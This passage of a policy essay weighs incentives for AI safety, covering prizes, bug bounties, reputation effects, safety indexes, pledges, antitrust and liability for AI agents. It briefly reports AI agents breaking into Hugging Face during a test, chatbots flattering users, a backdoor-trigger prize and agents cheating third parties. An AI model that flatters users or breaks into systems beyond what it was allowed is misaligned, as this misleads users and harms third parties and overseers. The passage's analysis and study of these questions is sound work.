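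Developers also help fund this research. OpenAI is contributing £5.6m, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports the government's argument that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. If the government is right, developers would gain a great deal from this research and could reasonably pay for more of it, as long as they don't choose the projects.

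It is unclear how long the money will last, and researchers will hesitate to change fields for a single grant. The government said in February 2026 that a second round was due to open. But according to the project's website, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Prizes and bounties

A prize is useful when the funder can recognise a solution but can't guess who will find it. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney doubts that anyone can define a solution to alignment precisely enough for a prize, and sees more promise in hardware. One idea is an advance market commitment for devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train them. Engineers could test whether such a device works and try to break it. Solutions to some interpretability problems are also easy to check. For instance, the trading firm Jane Street and the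 podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to whoever could find the trigger they had hidden in a model.

Prizes move the risk of failure from the funder to the researchers. A team with a one-in-four chance of winning won't spend $40m unless the prize is above $160m. If four such teams enter, they spend $160m between them and may duplicate much of each other's work. They also have a reason to hide their progress from one another. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for teams that publish partial results or instructive failures.

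Funders can also reward good work after it is done, without specifying it beforehand. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 in awards for research on corrigibility (keeping AI systems willing to accept correction), after giving out $27,000 in July. Harms chose the winners alone and calls the awards more ad hoc than he would like. Because the work was already done, the money can influence only future work, and only if researchers expect more prizes and can predict what the judge will value.

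Bug bounties pay outsiders who find weaknesses in a product. Software companies have offered them for decades, and in 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for techniques that could defeat its models' safeguards across many dangerous subjects. The company normally decides which reports count, and it has a reason to dismiss embarrassing ones. An outside judge could settle disputes and check that the company fixes the weaknesses.

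It makes more sense for developers to pay the bounties for faults found in their own models than for the government to pay them. Each fault then costs the developer money while the damage is still small, which gives it a reason to find faults before release. If the government paid, a careless developer would get free testing, and an employee could plant a fault and tip off a friend to claim the bounty.

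## Making reputation count

A developer that behaves badly can lose customers, staff and investors even if no one wins a lawsuit or passes a law. Suppose the developer in the running example makes $500m a year in profit. If skipping the testing were certain to cost it 6% of that, it would lose $30m a year, which equals its entire shortfall.

The loss is rarely certain, because reputation works through a chain of four steps. The developer's conduct has to become known. The people who hear about it have to understand it, and they have to care. They must also be able to go elsewhere. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the public learns about the skipped testing in a given year. Half the customers then understand what it means, 40% of those mind, and half of those who mind have another supplier they could use. If all customers are equally profitable, the expected loss is

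$500m × 25% × 50% × 40% × 50% = $12.5m a year

which is less than half of what it would take. If a law made the developer publish whether it had done the testing, the 25% would become 100% and the expected loss would rise to $50m. But if every rival skips the testing too, customers have nowhere better to go, and publishing the fact achieves nothing.

The developer may also fear losing business after a disaster. Testing cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, so this fear closes the gap only if a disaster would destroy at least $6bn of future profit (12 years' worth at the current rate), on top of the $2bn that courts can reach.

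### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county's hygiene inspectors began giving restaurants a grade card to put in the window. They had inspected restaurants for years, but customers had no easy way to see the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used the introduction of the cards to test whether showing customers the results made restaurants cleaner. Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, apparently because of bureaucratic delays, which helped to separate the effect of the cards from other changes.

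Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 other places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and their officials often cited the fall in illness.

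That last result now looks doubtful. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the cards were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994. Ho and colleagues also found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

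In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the fall in Los Angeles is insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, but suggest that the cards may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began four years before the cards were introduced.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results for revenue and inspection scores. So the evidence still suggests that customers cared about the grades and that restaurants responded, but it doesn't suggest that fewer people fell ill. Part of the rise in scores may also have come from more generous grading. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

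How people see the information also matters. San Francisco was already scoring restaurants on hygiene when the review site Yelp started showing the scores. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A special alert on the worst restaurants' pages cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

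Responses of this size would be large enough in the running example. If the developer had $2bn of revenue, losing 5% of it would mean $100m less in sales and perhaps $50m less in profit. But diners who leave a dirty restaurant are protecting themselves, whereas most victims of the $10bn disaster would never have been the developer's customers.

### Naming employers that break safety rules

Publicity can also change the behaviour of companies that nobody has named yet. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cut-off, which was $40,000 in most regions. Workplaces with penalties just above the cut-off are probably much like those just below it, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measured the effect of publicity by comparing what happened around the two groups.

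After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. The effect weakened with distance but was still visible up to 50 kilometres away. Injuries fell too. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of the agency said company lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine. One flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

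Workers seem to have been the most important audience. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) found a large improvement in areas with strong unions and none where unions were weak. In later slides, Johnson (2022) also reported a larger effect in places with robust local newspapers.

But unions also report violations to the regulator, so some employers may have feared another inspection more than damage to their reputation. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that after a press release, tips from workers at nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. It also found that the extra tips led to more inspections, so publicity and enforcement probably strengthened each other.

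An AI regulator could copy this policy at little expense by naming each developer that breaks a rule and explaining in plain language what it did. That would be especially useful where the maximum fine is only $1m. But in OSHA's case the people in danger were workers, who could quit, complain or bargain. A developer's engineers have the same options, but members of the public who could be harmed by AI mostly don't.

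### When an industry shares one reputation

If outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one, they will judge the whole industry by its worst accident. Each company then bears only part of the damage from its own carelessness. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found this problem within restaurant chains, where franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name instead of earning it.

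A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to police one another. Suppose a disaster at any of five similar AI developers would turn the public against them all. One developer's testing then protects the other four too. A developer acting alone needs $6bn of its own future profit at stake before testing pays, but if the five act together, $1.2bn each is enough. Acting together depends on whether they can make one another do the testing.

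After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. For most of the program's first decade, members assessed themselves, and those that ignored the codes faced few consequences.

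Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies in a sample of about 1,500. After allowing for plant size and products, they found that members reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Companies with something to hide may have joined to improve their reputation, so membership might not have caused the difference. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this and still found that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that members had fewer industrial accidents. An explosion is hard to hide and expensive for the company, whereas neighbours may never notice a slow release of chemicals.

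The operators of American nuclear plants were more successful. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute sends teams of engineers, some from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. The public doesn't see the grades, but the institute has shown them to all the operators' chief executives at a private meeting.

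| | Responsible Care in its early years | The nuclear operators' institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Members check themselves | The institute's staff and engineers from other operators |
| What a bad result costs | Very little | Embarrassment in front of other chief executives, and higher insurance premiums |
| Who stands behind the programme | Nobody with power over a particular member | A federal regulator that can close a plant |

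Peer pressure alone wasn't enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and its two most senior executives left. Companies took the institute's criticism seriously because the regulator could close their plants. The institute, in turn, could spot problems earlier than the regulator and explain them to people who ran similar plants.

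King draws similar lessons in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business. Programmes work better when campaigners or the threat of regulation can discipline members, and when outsiders check compliance. Responsible Care later required its members to have outside certification.

AI developers would find the nuclear model harder to copy. When the institute began, most nuclear operators had regional monopolies, so they wouldn't lose customers by showing a visiting engineer how a plant worked. AI developers compete with each other for customers and staff, and much of what an inspector would need to see is a trade secret.

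### Grades for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Seven outside experts read public documents and companies' survey answers, then grade the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance.

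The second set of scores in the table comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose, such as the sources of their training data.

| Developer | Safety index, December 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 | Transparency index, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
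| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Down 5 points |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Down 14 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Down 6 (Google) |
| Meta | D | D+ | Down 29 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | New, scored 26 |
| xAI | D | F | New, scored 14 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | New, scored 32 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Down 37 |

In the safety index's first edition, in 2024, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The leaders' grades have risen a little since, but between the two latest editions four developers fell and only Meta rose. Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI's latest average, for example, was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

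Meta did change its conduct by publishing a more detailed safety framework. Four other developers did the same, but the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching. The law may have done more than the index to prompt these changes.

The safety index also shows how hard it is to grade conduct from documents, since a company can run more tests than its rivals and still run them dangerously. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with many outside testers. The experts considered evidence up to June 3, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's tests.

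The transparency index provides better evidence that grades can change behaviour, at least for a while. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that every company that was scored in both years published something new, and that companies revealed new information on 16.6 of the 100 items on average. Scores rose partly because the researchers began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information.

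In 2025 the average fell back to 41. The criteria were stricter that year, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). An index that depends on companies' cooperation gets weaker when they decide that a bad score will do them little harm.

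Five of the largest developers finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. If so, an index will mostly improve the worst performers. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better, and IBM scored 95. Business customers are more likely to read and ask for such disclosures, which fits the second and third steps of the chain.

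A newer approach is to grade the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models generally doing worst. Buyers can use these results more easily than a grade for company governance. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, which may also produce better evidence about companies.

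### Whether customers, staff and investors react

Customers sometimes punish a company for harming outsiders. Johnson's 2017 draft cites research showing that BP's sales and profit margins fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill. Drivers could show their anger by using another petrol station, but a business that has built its product on one AI model can't switch as easily.

Comparable estimates for the AI incidents and disputes of 2026 are hard to find and would be hard to produce well. Developers release new models every few months, so a change in sales after the Hugging Face break-in could have several causes. The effect of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is also hard to measure, because the government's ban cut the company's sales directly while the publicity may have attracted other customers. Anthropic also had no public share price until November. A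 useful study would compare the developer concerned with its rivals on how many business customers renewed their contracts, or how many engineers accepted job offers. Developers have this information and could give it to researchers.

Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to help companies attract the best staff as well as customers. Engineers understand the product, can find another job and often care about its effects, so they meet most of the conditions for reputation to matter. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work analysing drone footage for the military. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. Staff also have interests of their own, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the board that was supposed to put the mission first.

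A good reputation can increase a company's losses from an accident. Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild found that carmakers known for quality suffered more in the market after recalls than other carmakers did. A developer that advertises its safety therefore has a stronger reason both to prevent incidents and to hide them.

### Voluntary pledges

A public promise makes later misconduct easier to recognise. In 2023 seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, that they would have outsiders test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

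The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". The most careful companies were among them, and Anthropic still received the highest grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

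The running example helps to explain why. With a faster rival in the market, the shortfall is $55m a year, so the developer will keep a promise to do the testing only if breaking it would cost at least 11% of its profit. Companies make such promises when the dangerous model is still years away and keeping them costs nothing, but they have to pay for the testing later, when competition is fiercest.

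Some of the weaker pledges now depend on what competitors do, which isn't always bad. If two developers each promise to test as long as the other does, and each can check, neither loses customers by being careful. If they can't check, each can claim that the other has stopped. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot if everyone cheats. An outside verifier could supply some of the trust, and a shared reputation makes the last condition more likely to hold.

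Pledges would also last longer if a company had to give notice before weakening one. It could publish the old and new wording, its reasons and the date of the change before it trains or releases a model that would break the original promise. Customers and staff would then have time to object.

### Coordination and competition law

The leaders of some developers have called for a coordinated pause or slowdown, but an agreement to delay new products could easily break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Good intentions are a weak defence, as the Supreme Court showed in 1978 when it rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Developers have asked for an antitrust waiver to let them coordinate, and the US regulator has objected.

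A broad waiver is risky because companies can also use cooperation to avoid precautions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though all three had the technology to do better. AI developers with permission to discuss safety could similarly agree on a low standard, or on one that only the largest companies could afford.

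A waiver would also solve only part of the problem, because an agreement to test would stop developers losing customers to faster rivals but would leave the original $30m shortfall. Left to themselves, developers might agree to skip the testing instead, unless they were worried enough about their shared reputation.

Much useful cooperation probably doesn't need an antitrust waiver. Developers can warn one another about faults and near misses, publish safety methods and support common tests, as long as they don't discuss prices or product plans. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an arrangement. A waiver for a joint pause should cover one specified activity for a limited time, let officials attend the developers' meetings and require the developers to publish what they agreed. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering every developer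 to do the same testing, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with their competitors.

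## Giving users reasons to avoid harming others

A developer that makes its AI system considerate of other people may lose customers to one that doesn't. The user chooses the system and benefits from its work, while a misleading sales pitch or a break-in harms somebody else. Even users who sincerely want AI systems to treat everyone fairly may prefer one that favours them.

### Self-driving cars

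*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about emergencies in which a self-driving car must either kill its passenger or run over pedestrians. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

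People were less willing to buy a car that minimised deaths than one that protected its passengers. In a survey of 259 people, who imagined riding with a family member, the median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for the car that minimised deaths and 50 for the one that protected its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points between ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

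A law could require every car to minimise deaths, but on average the 376 people in the fifth survey leaned against one. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore increase deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars. Suppose self-driving cars cause half as many deaths as ordinary ones, and the law would cut the remaining deaths by only 2% because these emergencies are rare. The law would then cause more deaths than it prevented if it deterred more than about 2% of buyers.

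The survey questions were hypothetical and concerned a product nobody could buy in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues expect attitudes to change. The surveys are therefore better evidence that the conflict exists than of how many buyers a law would deter.

### Flattering chatbots

Many chatbots tell users that they are in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 internet forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

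They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. The table shows the effect of support compared with criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
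|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | Up 62% | Down 28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | Up 43% | Down 21% |
| Live conversation about a real dispute | 800 | Up 25% | Down 10% |

In the live conversations, these changes were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after support. A missing apology affects someone who took no part in the chat, so it is an externality, though usually a small one.

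Users rated the quality of the supportive replies 9–15% higher, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more willing to use the model again. A developer that reduces flattery may therefore lose business. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem and suggest that regulators require developers to test models for flattery before release.

However, the experiments didn't include a balanced adviser. According to an earlier draft of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have preferred the other chatbot simply because they disliked being condemned. In the live conversations, nobody checked who was at fault, so some participants may have been in the right. The experiments also measured what people intended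 to do just afterwards, not whether they later made up with the other person.

### When a user chooses restraint

The running example concerns a developer's decision, so a smaller example is more useful here. Suppose a user has an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and can switch off its restrictions. Without them the agent earns the user $100 more per task, but has a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 loss to somebody else. The expected loss is $200, so society is $100 worse off each time. The user will keep the restrictions on only if

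share of the loss the user bears × 2% × $10,000 > $100

which means that the user must bear more than half of the loss.

Even a law that makes users pay for all the harm they cause may not give them enough reason to prevent it. If victims can identify the user and win their case only 40% of the time, the user bears 40% of the loss on average and leaves the restrictions off. A user who has only $4,000 to lose makes the same choice, and many users couldn't pay for even a moderate loss.

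### Liability for what an agent does

American law might not hold users liable for what their agents do. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the same article, Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". A victim can still accuse a user of negligence, but Eastland found that the law on users' responsibility is unsettled.

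Courts are unlikely to let companies blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and made the airline compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. That passenger was a customer with a small, obvious loss, whereas a stranger whose data an AI agent has deleted may not know whose agent did it.

Congress has focused on developers. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care, while Hawley's bill would make users liable only if they were reckless. A negligence rule would give the user in the example enough reason to keep the restrictions on if courts treated switching them off as careless. The user would then expect to pay $200 per task with the restrictions off and nothing with them on. The court would need little more than a record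 of whether the restrictions were on.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, duties of their own. The act calls them all deployers, whether or not they build the system into a product. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists these duties:

- Follow the instructions that come with the system.
- Put competent, trained people in charge of overseeing it, with the authority to act.
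- Monitor it, and stop using it and alert the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk.
- Report serious incidents immediately, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.
- Tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or price their life and health insurance, must also assess how the AI could affect people's rights before they start using it, according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended act. Users who break the duties in Article 26 can be fined €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*).

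These duties suit users who can't estimate risks, because an employer can follow instructions without knowing how often the software goes wrong. But the developer writes the instructions, so it can forbid every risky use in the small print and leave its customers to take the blame. Regulators should therefore check that customers could follow the instructions and still find the system useful.

Like the act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties don't apply yet. They also leave out most users. The act's definition of a deployer, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* reproduces, excludes personal, non-professional use, and an agent that does general office work would usually not count as high-risk. If a company adapts such a system for a high-risk purpose, it takes on the developer's duties as well. The original developer must then give it documents and access for testing,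 unless the developer has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

### Terms of use and defaults

Developers can act faster than courts by closing a user's account. Their terms of use generally forbid fraud, hacking and other serious harm. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic said it had banned accounts after a criminal used them to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

In the example, closing the account after every loss deters the user only if they expect a ban to cost them more than $5,000 in future profit. It is unlikely to deter a user who can open a new account or switch to a rival for $500. The threat is stronger if the developer can catch the behaviour before it does damage. If the developer has a 5% chance per task of noticing that someone has evaded the restrictions, $2,000 of future profit is enough. Developers could make bans harder to escape by verifying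 customers' identities and sharing the names of serious offenders, with a right of appeal for people banned by mistake. These measures don't work on users who have downloaded the model and run it privately.

Defaults, the settings that apply unless a user changes them, can have large effects even when changing them is easy. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees at an American company took part in its pension plan when they were enrolled unless they opted out, compared with fewer than half when they had to sign up. Leaving an agent's restrictions on by default would protect others from users who never think about the setting.

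A safer default setting would have much less effect on users who know what they are giving up. Somebody who runs 1,000 tasks a year would gain $100,000 by changing the setting once. Developers can make the setting harder to change, for instance by asking for proof of identity or a reason, and can switch the restrictions back on after each task. They can also offer a benefit to users who keep the safer setting, as Microsoft did when it promised copyright protection only to customers who used its filters.

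### Reputation and deposits for agents

When AI agents deal mostly with each other, they can refuse to work with an agent that has a bad record. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for such a market. Every agent, including any created by another agent, would have a permanent digital identity tied to a verified legal owner. An agent that broke the rules would lose its identity credentials, and so its access to the market. Without the link to an owner, the user of a banned agent could start again with a new one.

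A reputation system protects third parties only if they can contribute to it. An agent that cheats third parties for its user may still get excellent reviews from the user and from everyone it trades with. The system would have to accept complaints from third parties and check them, since rivals could file false ones.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that owners pay a deposit before their agents take on tasks with serious consequences. If an independent AI judge found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or an insurance pool. This solves the problem of users who can't pay, because the money is collected in advance. In the example, the deposit must be more than $5,000 if the judge catches every loss. If the judge also wrongly took the deposit in 1% of tasks done with the restrictions on, the deposit would have to be more than $10,000.

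The deposit must also grow with the number of tasks. Suppose a user puts down $6,000 and runs 100 tasks at once with the restrictions off. The user gains $10,000 and has an 87% chance of losing the deposit, so the expected loss is only about $5,200. A separate deposit for each task would prevent this, but would tie up $600,000 and exclude many small users. Insurance would be cheaper for them, if the premium depended on whether the restrictions were on.

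Nobody has tested these proposals at scale. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate an AI judge, and that safety checks may make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. They suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, but only customers who care about what a certificate certifies will pay the higher price. They would also charge agents directly for some externalities, such as filling a shared database with repetitive material. Charging for repetition is easier than charging for rare harms because the market operator can measure it immediately.

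### Dividing responsibility between developer and user

Suppose a law makes the developer pay 60% of the loss and the user 40%. The user's share is $80 per task, so the user switches the restrictions off. The developer then expects to pay $120 per unrestricted task. If it can see the setting, it can charge $120 extra for those tasks, so the user faces the full $200 and leaves the restrictions on. If the developer instead charges everyone the same monthly fee, careful users pay for careless ones, and the fee gives no one a reason to keep the restrictions on.

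Splitting damage by a fixed percentage causes a further problem when both the developer and the user can prevent harm. Suppose the agent also has a fault that causes an expected $100 of damage per task whatever the setting, and the developer could remove it for $60 per task. The developer will do so only if it bears more than 60% of the damage, but the user must bear more than 50% to keep the restrictions on, so no single split achieves both. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) describes the general problem that when two sides share a loss, each gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so both take too little care.

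It is better to divide responsibility according to who made each decision. The developer should pay for faults in the agent and for risks it didn't disclose, and the user should pay for the consequences of switching off a safeguard or ignoring a clear warning. Logs would help courts determine who was responsible. Victims should be able to claim the whole loss from either party, leaving the developer and user to divide the bill between themselves. A developer would then have a reason to check whether a customer can pay before providing an unrestricted agent.

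### What happened when aircraft makers gained immunity

Making the manufacturer pay can also make users careless, and Helland and Tabarrok found evidence of this among pilots. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. The manufacturers could do little to change aircraft they had already built, so any sudden change in accidents probably came from pilots and owners.

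Helland and Tabarrok found, in a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, that losing the right to sue reduced an aircraft's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%. The published version of the study put the fall at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Owners retired old aircraft sooner, and night flying fell by about two-thirds. Pilots also seem to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans more often. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no such fall, which makes a coincidence less likely. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 gave a similar estimate, but it was not statistically significant.

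The aviation study doesn't show that immunity for AI developers would make users more careful about third parties. A pilot is usually on board when the aircraft crashes, so if the pilot's family can't sue the maker, more of the loss falls on the person who decides whether to fly at night. But when an AI user harms a stranger who can't sue the developer, the stranger bears the loss unless the user is liable. US Congress' *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (1994) made this distinction by letting people who were not on board continue to sue, so the study can't show what happens when bystanders lose that right. The Act also kept makers liable if they had knowingly concealed important safety information from the regulator, which would be a sensible condition for any protection that AI developers receive.

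AI developers can also do more than aircraft makers could, because they can update or withdraw a model that customers already use. Immunity would weaken their reason to do so.

Too much liability can also reduce safety, as the aircraft industry's experience suggests. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying old aircraft, which raised the accident rate by 25–35%, and some bought home-built ones, which were even more dangerous. Other factors may have contributed to such a large fall in sales. But if liability makes carefully supervised AI models expensive, some users may turn to downloaded models with no supervision.

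### Users who can't judge the risk

These calculations assume that the user knows about the 2% risk, and most users won't. A user who thinks it is 0.5% will expect full liability to cost $50 per task and will switch the restrictions off. Users often won't learn the risk from experience, because someone who runs 30 unrestricted tasks has a 55% chance of seeing no losses. Users also can't easily tell a biased system from a fair one. In the chatbot experiments, participants described the supportive and critical models as objective about equally often.

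The developer can estimate the risk better than the user can, because across 10,000 unrestricted tasks it would see about 200 losses if people reported them. If the law makes the developer liable to victims and lets it charge for each unrestricted task, the developer can include the risk in the charge. The user then only has to compare a $200 charge with a $100 gain.

But users know things the developer doesn't, such as which accounts they have connected to the agent and whether a mistake would hurt anyone. Shifting all the liability to the developer would remove users' reason to use that knowledge. The objection is also weak when a user deliberately overrides a warning, since it takes no expertise to see that a safeguard is off. The right policy therefore depends on what a user can reasonably be expected to know.

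| User | What the user can judge | Most suitable instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Private person | Whether a safeguard is off, but not how risky that is | Safe defaults, a price for riskier settings, and liability for ignoring clear warnings |
| Employer or lender | Whom its decisions affect and how well its staff check them, but not hidden faults in the model | Specific legal duties, and liability for its own decisions |
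| Company running thousands of agents | How often its agents cause losses | Full liability, backed by deposits or insurance |
| Criminal | The harm, which may be the purpose | Criminal penalties, identity checks and loss of access |

Incentives for users are weakest when the user is a criminal who expects to remain anonymous. Such a person will ignore fines, deposits and lawsuits, so preventing the harm depends mainly on what the developer allows the model to do.
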